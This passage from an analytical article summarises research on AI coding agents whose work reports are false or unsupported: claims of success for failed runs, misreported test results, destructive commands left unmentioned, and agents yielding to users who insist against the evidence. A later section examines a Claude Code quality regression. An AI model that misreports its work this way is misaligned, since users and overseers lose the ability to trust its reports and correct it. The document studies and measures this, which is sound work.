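| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | the agent gives a wrong count, or a verdict that the output doesn't establish |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | the agent presents a possible cause as the established one |
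| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | a real result belongs to another feature, service or version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a claim can belong to several categories. Two of the researchers coded the claims independently, with an average kappa of 0.757 across 11 narrower subtypes.

The 69.3% is a share of the problems that a user noticed and the agent conceded, and the mix of problems across all reports may be different. Users easily notice that a feature still doesn't work, but they may never find out that an explanation of its cause was wrong.

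Many of the reports described real edits and passing checks. The errors were often about which object, conditions or version those edits and checks applied to, as three of the cases show.

In the first case, an agent pushed a fix and reported that the production service was "deployed and healthy". A health check on that service had succeeded, but the result showed an older commit. Later checks found that the old process was still running and the new build hadn't started.

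In the second case, an agent rebuilt a plugin for the harness OpenCode and tested whether it would start with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". When the user tried it in OpenCode, it still hung. The test supported only the narrower claim that the plugin starts by itself with a mock client.

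In the third case, the agent pushed to the wrong repository. It merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch to the main repository and reported "Done", but the user's pull request tracked a branch in a contributor's own copy. Comparing the pull request's latest commit with the agent's would have revealed the mistake, whereas searching the log for a successful push would have wrongly confirmed the report.

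An agent can also write a command that discards the evidence. In another session, the agent ran the code checker Biome and kept only the output lines containing "Checked". The remaining output was "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.", and the agent reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error and showed that Biome can print this summary alongside error messages, so the summary established only that the check had run.

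Sorting out such a claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median 3) and 12.7 minutes of recorded response and execution time (median 5.6). Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.9% of messages from other sessions. The failing software probably caused some of that dissatisfaction, so the whole difference can't be attributed to the reports.

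### More than a third of sampled reports

The 339 claims can't show how common the problem is, because each one came from a known complaint. To estimate how common it is, Yang and colleagues drew 500 random SWE-chat sessions and looked for one report in each. They excluded sessions without a usable report and messages that weren't about work, which left 435 reports. They labelled a claim unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established.

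Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more.

The 37% figure counts reports with at least one contradicted or unsupported claim. Some of the unsupported claims may have been true, so the share of reports containing a falsehood may be lower. The figure also counts a report with one bad claim among ten the same as a report that was wrong throughout. Individual claims were more reliable than whole reports. The study's published error rates for its detector imply that about 480 of 2,356 claims, or roughly one in five, were unfaithful.

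The sampling and annotation also limit the figure:

- One researcher annotated the reports and another verified the result. This is a weaker safeguard than two people working independently, because the second person starts from the first one's answers.
- Unresolved claims, and claims that the annotators didn't extract, count as no problem. This makes the rate lower than a complete check would.
- Each session contributed at most one report, however long it was, so reports from long sessions had a smaller chance of selection.
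- The sample inherits SWE-chat's bias towards early adopters and sessions that led to a commit.

Yang and colleagues accordingly present the 37.24% as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat.

### Letting a model do the checking

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to automate the comparison. It receives the report and the session up to that point, lists the checkable claims, compares each with the records, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts. The four categories above guide what it looks for. It never receives the user's later reaction, which could reveal the correct verdict.

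For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material with a plain request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" They scored both methods with F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of unfaithful claims that raise an alarm):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| On unfaithful claims | FaithDetector | Plain prompt |
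|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90.93% | 78.75% |
| Recall | 86.98% | 59.71% |
| F1 | 88.91% | 67.92% |

FaithDetector caught about 420 of the 480 unfaithful claims and raised about 40 false alarms. The plain prompt caught about 290 and raised nearly 80.

In one report, the agent said a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls. The code actually loaded them only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector detected this mismatch, which the plain prompt missed.

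Part of the gap may come from the plain prompt, which didn't define "unfaithful", so the model may have ignored small overstatements that the annotators counted. FaithDetector was built around the annotators' categories, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotations and the detector may share errors. A test against another team's annotations would be more convincing.

One of FaithDetector's false alarms arose because it required stronger evidence than the annotators did. An agent reported that `npm install`, which installs a project's JavaScript packages, had generated `package-lock.json`. The log showed that the file hadn't existed beforehand and that the command had succeeded in the same folder. The annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but FaithDetector flagged it because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

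The annotators' rule is more practical, since an agent can't confirm every side effect of every command. But applying it requires knowing the tool, because some commands can succeed without changing a file. An analyst who has the delivered files can settle the question by checking them.

Models do much worse when they have to judge a whole run. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents in the benchmark tau2-bench. He calls a run a false success if the agent claims to have completed the request but the final database fails the benchmark's check. Five judge models read such runs under five different prompts, and in one condition they also had the full task specification. He scored them by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no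 judge exceeded 0.65.

The agents' own wording misled the judges. Regardless of the outcome, the judges gave higher completion scores to runs that contained confident completion phrases, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple classifier based only on words and word pairs reached 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen.

FaithDetector's better results are consistent with this, because it uses a newer model, has to cite evidence for each claim, and answers an easier question. It has to decide whether a log supports a claim, not whether the agent carried out the customer's request correctly. A word-based classifier can help the reader choose which runs to read first, but it can't identify which claim is wrong.

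### Why other studies find different rates

Published rates of misreporting range from a few percent to three quarters, mainly because studies count different things as a problem and use different denominators.

The choice of denominator can change the rate of false success claims nearly sixfold. In Advani's customer-service data, agents falsely claimed success in 616 of 1,730 failed runs, or 35.6%. Those 616 runs make up 6.2% of all 9,876 runs. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in everyday apps, agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of failed runs. That figure comes from older models such as GPT-4o and excludes runs in which the agent stopped without stating whether it had succeeded.

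False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail tasks, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user could check the state of the device. An agent may be less likely to claim a success that the user can immediately test, but telecom was the only setting with such a check, so something else about its tasks could explain the difference.

The studies also differ in who looked for the problem. Tang and colleagues found it in 22.58% of developers' objections, or about 3,640 episodes in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions contained such an episode. The rate per report must be lower, since a session can contain several reports. Yang and colleagues' annotators found problems in 37% of reports because they checked each claim against the log, which few developers do.

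In Tang and colleagues' data, the share of inaccurate self-reporting rose significantly over time overall, but there was no significant rise within code editors alone or command-line tools alone. The share was higher for command-line tools (26.7%) than for editors (20.4%), and command-line tools make up more of the later sessions. The changing mix of tools may therefore explain part of the rise, so the data doesn't establish that agents have become less honest.

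Studies also differ in how much evidence they require. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and counted a final report as a problem only if the records contradicted it. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on building a new agent and 3 of 19 on improving one, or about 15% of the total. All nine were among the 40 reports that claimed completion; the other 21 admitted partial work or failure.

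An admission of failure is probably more trustworthy than a claim of success, but it also contains less that the record could contradict. With only 21 cases, the true rate of contradicted admissions could still be as high as 13%.

The nine cases also leave out most of the work that fell short. Newly built agents scored an average of 11.2 out of 100 on the benchmark's hidden cases, but Wang and colleagues did not count a report as wrong merely because the product failed those cases, which the builder had never seen. Under Advani's definition, which compares the claim with the outcome, many more reports would count as wrong.

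Even a "contradicted" label can depend on how the claim is read. In one of the nine cases, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both examples it was given, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. By the definitions used here, a claim to have tested that file would be contradicted, but a claim that the file works would only be unsupported.

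### Actions that the report leaves out

Checking each claim in a report against the log can't reveal omissions. If an agent deletes a folder and doesn't mention it, every sentence in its report may still be accurate. The analyst therefore also has to search the log for consequential actions that the user would expect to hear about, such as deletions, changes to tests, and pushes to a shared branch, and check that the report mentions them.

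In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) counted unsupported claims and omissions together. He ran 14 combinations of model and harness through six small programming scenarios, three times each. A run counted as a problem if the agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then wrote almost nothing. Gemini CLI had 5 such runs out of 18 and Claude Code had 2, while most combinations had none.

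The count can't be compared with a rate of false claims because it also includes very short messages, which are problems under the third rule. Eighteen runs are too few to rank the products. Most agents may have had a clean record because the scenarios were short and gave them less to forget or misdescribe.

### Ten fixes announced by one agent

A small case study illustrates how much a failure rate can depend on the checking rule. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined ten code fixes that an agent had announced on the AITRAP platform. They searched the named file for the safeguard the agent said it had added. Four of the ten claims failed this test, which they take as evidence that such announcements need independent checks.

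The details of the four failures are less alarming. In two, the safeguard was in a different file from the one the agent named. In the third, it was in a file with the right name, but in a folder the search didn't cover. The fourth failure can't be reproduced, because the pattern does appear in the named file. The safeguards for all ten claims therefore existed somewhere, although a text search can't show that they worked.

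A second test required the file's modification time to be no earlier than the announcement. It would fail an agent that finished its fix before announcing it, which is the normal order. Lei and Lei also did the checking themselves, and one of them operated the account that made the announcements. The study supports their point that a reader should check an announced fix, but its 40% figure is not a useful estimate of how often agents invent one.

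The table puts the rates side by side.

| Study | What counts as a problem | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | at least one contradicted or unsupported claim | 435 sampled reports | 37.24% |
| Tang and colleagues | a developer objected to an inaccurate account of the work | 16,118 episodes of objection or correction | 22.58% |
| Wang and colleagues | the records contradict a claim of completion | 61 final reports | 9 reports (15%) |
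| Parikh | a false test claim, an unmentioned destructive command or a near-silent edit | 18 runs per combination | 5 for Gemini CLI, 2 for Claude Code, 0 for most |
| Advani, tau2-bench | the agent claimed success in a failed run | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | the agent claimed success in a failed run | 1,879 failed runs with a stated result | 75.8% |
| Lei and Lei | the announced safeguard was not found in the named file | 10 announced fixes | 4 fixes |

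Yang and colleagues' figure is the most relevant for a user deciding how far to trust an ordinary work report, because they started from reports instead of failures or complaints. But it measures how often reports need correcting, not how often the work fails.

### Error and intent

A mismatch between a report and the record does not show that the agent meant to deceive anyone. To deceive, an agent would have to internally represent the claim as false, or at least doubtful, and make it anyway in order to mislead. A log of calls and results contains little direct evidence of how the agent represented the claim or whether it intended to mislead.

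Many mismatches have simpler explanations than deception. When the user questioned the "Done" in the pull-request case, the agent inspected the branches and tried another push, which also failed to update the pull request. It found only afterwards that it had been using the wrong repository, so this looks like confusion. For the two misplaced fixes on AITRAP, Lei and Lei note that the agent may have edited the wrong file, or edited the right one and named the wrong one. The commit history might show which happened, but neither would be evidence of deception.

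Even a decision made outside the session can make a report wrong. In one AgentSWE run, GPT-5.5 described improvements to a file that were missing from the delivered version. The agent had made those changes in its fourth round of work, but the benchmark automatically delivered the third-round version because that version had scored higher.

The log can still narrow the possibilities by showing whether the contradicting evidence reached the model. An agent can't have concealed a test failure that a subagent, truncated output or compaction kept out of its context.

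In a more troubling case, the model had received evidence that contradicted its report. Qwen3.6 declared a web-research agent complete and validated, with all its citations in order, one round after receiving feedback that scored both test cases at 5 out of 100 and found no matching citations. Qwen3.6 may have overlooked the feedback rather than decided to hide it, since models often overlook text in a long context.

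A later admission doesn't settle the question either, because an agent may agree with an objection only because the user insists, without having checked it. Parikh tested this by having users insist on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six replies, while Claude Code never went along without mentioning it. An analyst should therefore check the admission against the record, just like the original claim.

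About 48% of the causes that Tang and colleagues assigned to inaccurate self-reporting were "cannot determine". They suggest that training may be partly responsible, because it is easier to reward working code and confident completion than an honest account of what remains undone. They can't test this hypothesis with their logs. Researchers could give the same agent the same task and results, and vary only whether it has something to gain from claiming success. If false claims became more common when the agent stood to gain, that would be better evidence about motive than any single log.

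### When the work has to be rerun

Some claims can't be settled from existing records, so the analyst has to run the code. Running the code can check claims about the present state of the work, such as "the function accepts this date", but not claims about the past. If an agent says it ran the tests before it committed, only a record from that time can confirm it.

A new test can also find errors that a perfect comparison of report and log would miss. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added a second model, the critic, to review the work before the harness accepted it. The critic started with an empty context and could run its own checks in the sandbox, but was not permitted to change the work. It sent its findings back to the coding agent for repair.

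In one task, an agent translated a program from COBOL into Python. Its version passed the agent's own comparisons with valid and invalid transactions, so the trace would have supported a report that those checks had passed. But the critic tried a subtraction with a negative result. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the COBOL format leaves out, and this broke the record's layout. The agent reproduced the error, corrected it and passed the benchmark's tests.

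In another task, the agent had to write a search pattern for log files. It tested the pattern and declared the task complete, but the critic found that the pattern missed dates that came before the network address. Someone reading the agent's log could have confirmed that it ran its tests without learning that they omitted this case.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a task-first critic, which derived its checks from the user's requirements alone, with a claim-guided critic, which also used the agent's assumptions and claims. They gave each critic either the agent's changes or the changes and the whole trace. The table shows the average percentage-point gain in tasks solved across seven coding models.

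| The critic received | Approach | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only | task-first | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Changes only | claim-guided | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Changes and trace | task-first | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Changes and trace | claim-guided | +8.4 | +6.1 |

The task-first critic did slightly better in three of the four comparisons. The differences are small, and with only about 30 tasks from each benchmark, they may be due to chance. Beginning with the requirements still makes sense because a reviewer who tests only what the agent claimed won't notice a requirement that the agent forgot.

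Review by the critic raised the total cost by at most 25%. Making the agent recheck its own work, by having the harness reject its first attempt to finish, raised the cost by 48% to 76% and usually helped less. The study measured how many tasks the agents solved after repairs, not how often the critic's findings were right, so it is only indirect evidence on how well a critic would judge a report.

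A rerun has to use the delivered version, in an environment similar enough to the original for the result to apply to it. This is often impossible for a live service. Nobody can now rerun the health check on the production server as it was when the agent called it healthy. Yang and colleagues also could not restore the original environments from their transcripts. Without a record of the older commit in the log, the right verdict would have been "undecidable".

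The constructed session is easier to check because the delivered file still exists and the analyst can rerun the script from call 4 and the project's tests. If either fails, the analyst can undo the `sed` edit in a copy of the project and rerun what failed to see whether the late rename broke the code.

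## Attributing a change in behaviour to the model, the harness or the task

Analysts can also use session logs to compare an agent's current and past behaviour. If an agent reads less before editing than it did two months earlier, the cause may be the model, the harness, the tasks or the way the analyst counted. A public dispute about Claude Code in spring 2026 shows how hard it is to separate these causes.

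On 2 April 2026, according to VentureBeat, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, filed issue 42796 on Claude Code's GitHub repository. She wrote that the tool had regressed so far that she could not trust it with complex engineering. Her evidence came from 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls. Reads per edit had fallen from 6.6 to 2.0, and the agent more often tried to stop before finishing the work. Her collaborator Ben Vanik posted the full analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, the model whose behaviour was in question, did the counting and wrote the analysis from the logs.

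### What the issue counted

The issue's ratio is the number of calls that read a file, excluding searches, for each call that edits one. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* instead describes it as the number of files read for each file edited. If an agent reads one file six times and edits it twice, the ratio is three when counting calls but one when counting files. A broader ratio in the issue, of research calls to all calls that change files, fell from 8.7 to 2.8.

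| Period | Reads per edit | Reads, share of calls | Edits, share of calls | Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January – 12 February | 6.6 | 46.5% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| 13 February – 7 March | 2.8 | 37.7% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| 8 – 23 March | 2.0 | 31.0% | 15.4% | 33.7% |

The analysis's conclusion that the model "stopped reading code before modifying it" is too strong. Reads still made up almost a third of all calls in March, and the ratio of reads to edits fell more because the share of edits rose than because the share of reads fell. The ratio would have fallen to 4.4 if only the share of reads had changed, and to 3.0 if only the share of edits had changed.

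The early period is also a weak baseline. It contains roughly 16,000 tool calls, or 7% of the total. This estimate is based on the period's 72 edits without a recent read, which were 6.2% of its edits and so imply about 1,160 edits. The weekly ratio was already falling steeply during the period, from 21.8 to 6.3 to 5.2. Most of the logs from January, when Vanik says the tool worked as he expected, no longer existed.

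The evidence for early stopping comes from a hook that ran whenever the agent tried to end its turn. If the agent's last message contained a phrase such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue", the hook made the agent carry on. The hook fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before. But Vanik wrote it in response to the behaviour and added each phrase after a particular incident. If the earlier count of zero comes from the hook's own log, it may only mean that the hook didn't exist yet. Running the same phrase list over the older messages would show whether the agent used those phrases before 8 March.

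Only 18 of the 173 matches were in the category for premature stopping, so the total is not a count of sessions that stopped early. Another 73 were phrases the agent used to disown a failure, such as "existing issue". Some phrases on the list, such as "existing bug" and "next session", can also appear in a good report.

Several of the totals don't agree. The five categories of phrases add up to 149 and the daily counts to 176, even though the daily counts supposedly cover only some of the projects. The analysis gives 1,498 model requests for all of February, which is hard to reconcile with about 16,000 tool calls in the two weeks to 12 February. These discrepancies don't overturn the trend in reads per edit, but someone should have recomputed the figures independently of the model that produced them.

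The issue also reports that, between the first period and the third, user interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls, and visible self-corrections such as "oh wait" rose from 8.2 to 21.0. These measures are harder to dismiss because an analyst can count both in old and new logs. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions another possible explanation, that users notice more flaws once they are used to a tool. That could raise the number of interruptions, but it wouldn't make the agent correct itself more often.

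### The proposed cause and Anthropic's replies

Laurenzo and Vanik attributed the change in behaviour to a reduction in the model's thinking, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Claude Code began hiding this text from the logs on 5 March and hid all of it from 12 March, so they estimated the length of the hidden thinking from a signature that Claude Code stores with each block. In 7,146 blocks where both were available, the lengths of the signature and the thinking had a correlation of 0.971.

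By this estimate, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 560 in the first days of March. It was about 600 after the redaction was complete. The issue's figures are therefore evidence against the redaction as a cause, because the decline came before it and didn't continue afterwards. The median is also a poor measure of total thinking, because it falls if the model thinks more often but in shorter blocks, and it ignores turns with no thinking.

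Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on GitHub and, as bcherny, on Hacker News. He said that the redaction changed only the display, and that someone analysing local files could mistake missing text for missing thinking. He also named two changes that would have affected how deeply the model thought. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, which lets the model vary how long it thinks. On 3 March it had lowered the default effort, a setting that trades thinking against speed and cost, to medium.

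In the same discussion, the analyst replied that thinking had stayed shallow even with effort at the maximum and adaptive thinking off. He suspected that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load. VentureBeat reports that Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic denied on X that the company degrades its models to cope with demand.

Cherny later read five transcripts from another user, whose sessions had used high effort throughout. The turns in which the model had invented facts contained no reasoning, while turns with deep reasoning were correct. Cherny concluded that adaptive thinking was giving some turns too little reasoning, and suggested turning it off while the team investigated. In uncontrolled reports, one user said that this made a huge difference, while the user who had supplied the transcripts said that results were still poor.

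### The dates against the postmortem

On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products:

- On 4 March (a day later than in Cherny's account), it lowered the default effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it tried to save costs by clearing old thinking once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model gradually lost its record of why it had done things. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
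- On 16 April, it told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic said that its API, through which programs send requests to the model, was unaffected. The model could still have done less thinking in Claude Code, because the harness sends the effort setting with each request, and a lower setting can produce shallower work from the same model.

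The issue's logs end on 1 April, and its third period ends on 23 March, so the dates rule out several explanations.

| Change | Date | Fall to 2.8 by mid-February | Further fall to 2.0 in March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking | 9 February | possible for part of it | possible |
| Lower default effort | 4 March | too late | possible |
| Redaction of thinking | 5–12 March | too late | unlikely, as estimated thinking didn't fall further |
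| Caching bug | 26 March | too late | too late, though it may have affected the last week of logs |
| Limit on message length | 16 April | too late | too late |

The weekly ratio was 2.8 reads per edit in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first change in the postmortem. By then, 3.8 of the total fall of 4.6 had already happened. Lower effort could explain some of the remaining 0.8, but only in sessions that used the default effort level, and Vanik's reply suggests that at least some of his did not.

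InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit align closely with the three causes Anthropic described. The symptoms are similar, but the dates don't match for most of the decline. Willison (2026) writes that the harness was at fault, not the models. That is a fair reading of the three changes, but it doesn't establish what happened in February.

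Adaptive thinking fits the February dates best. The ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in the week after it became the default, and the estimated length of thinking dropped in the same month. But adaptive thinking arrived with a new model, so the dates alone can't separate their effects. Adaptive thinking also can't explain the earlier drop from 21.8 to 6.3. The postmortem lists neither change as a cause, and most of the logged change remains unexplained.

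One Hacker News commenter who used Claude models through a different harness, pi, also reported a sharp decline over the previous month. If measurements confirmed this, it would be evidence that the cause was not limited to Claude Code.

### How the ratio can fall without less inspection

Reads per edit can also change because some reads are recorded in a different log. Suppose an agent makes 66 reads and 10 edits, and later does the same work but assigns 46 of the reads to a subagent with its own log. The main agent's log then shows 2 reads per edit instead of 6.6, although the total number of reads is the same.

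| | Reads in the main log | Reads in the subagent's log | Edits | Ratio in the main log | Ratio in both logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66 | 0 | 10 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| After | 20 | 46 | 10 | 2.0 | 6.6 |

The main log shows exactly the fall described in the issue, although the total number of reads has not changed. The share of edits without a recent read would probably rise too.

Delegation could explain some of the fall, since subagents made 26% of the model requests in Vanik's March data. But the analysis doesn't give their share for early February or state whether the ratio includes their reads. If it does, delegation explains none of the fall.

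The ratio also depends on how the agent edits and reads files. If it makes the same change in 33 small edits instead of 10 larger ones, 66 reads again give a ratio of 2.0. The ratio also falls if the agent prints files with shell commands instead of the read tool, or reads a file once in full instead of in several pieces.

The work had also changed. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March, he began running five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. An agent may need to read much more in a new codebase than when it is making small corrections to finish a familiar feature. According to the dates in the issue, this expansion came after the steepest part of the fall, so it could explain some of the decline in March but not the drop in mid-February. Calculating the ratio separately for each project would show how much of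 the March decline it explains.

### What a sound comparison needs

The agent has to attempt the same tasks before and after to rule out the tasks as the cause of a change. VentureBeat describes a popular post claiming that Opus 4.6 had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% on a test of hallucination. The software researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the first score came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks that both runs shared, the score fell only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one invented answer, and the test had no repeat runs.

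The company Marginlab runs Claude Code on the same 50 programming tasks every day and records its tool calls and results. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's pass rate has to change by about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with 350 runs and 2.3 points with 1,400. Anthropic's limit on message length was in place for four days, which would give 200 runs. Even if the limit lowered the pass rate by three points, the tracker could hardly have detected the drop with so few runs.

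Fixed tasks also have to include the conditions under which a fault occurs. The caching bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a benchmark that runs each task without a break would never trigger it.

A tracker can detect a decline without identifying its cause. Marginlab always uses the newest Claude Code release and the best available model, according to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, so a change in either could cause a drop. To separate the two, an analyst has to change one at a time, as TraceProbe did by running one model in two harnesses. The figures below are invented and show mean reads per edit on one set of tasks.

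| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| New model | 3.0 | 2.0 |

effect of the harness = new harness − old harness, with the same model

effect of the model = new model − old model, with the same harness

Here the new harness lowers the ratio by 0.6 with the old model and by 1.0 with the new one, while the new model lowers it by 3.6 with the old harness and by 4.0 with the new one. Most of the change would therefore come from the model, though the two also interact. Settings such as effort and adaptive thinking need the same comparison, because a user can change them without changing the model or the harness.

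The analyst needs a record of all these versions for each run. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists Claude Code releases on 17 and 18 April 2026, so "Claude Code in April" doesn't identify a single version of the harness. Even the release number may not be enough. Anthropic had trouble reproducing the caching bug partly because of an experiment that ran only on its internal servers. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed thinking also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. A complete record would therefore include the settings and standing instructions sent with each request.

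The comparison should include all subagent logs, each matched to the session that started it and labelled with the model used. InfoQ reports that users complain Claude Code delegates work to the smaller model Haiku more often than they expect. If Haiku does the reading in one period and Opus in the other, a total across all logs will count the reads correctly but mix two models.

Finally, each task needs several runs in each condition, because the same agent can take a different route each time. The number of sessions matters more than the number of calls, since the calls within a session depend on each other. The runs should also alternate between conditions on the same days. In benvanik's analysis, the estimated median thinking length after the redaction was 373 characters at 7 pm Pacific time and 988 at 11 pm. If that difference is real, running one version in the evening and the other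 at night could make two identical agents appear to differ.

An analyst can't rerun February's service, but Laurenzo's team could still learn more from ordinary logs. Each response in a Claude Code log normally names the model, so they could check whether the ratio fell when Opus 4.6 replaced its predecessor or only later. They could also compare sessions that used the default effort with sessions explicitly set to high, since the change on 4 March should have affected only the default sessions. Anthropic reversed that change on 7 April, so if lower effort had reduced the reading, the ratio should have risen again after that date in default-effort sessions on similar work.
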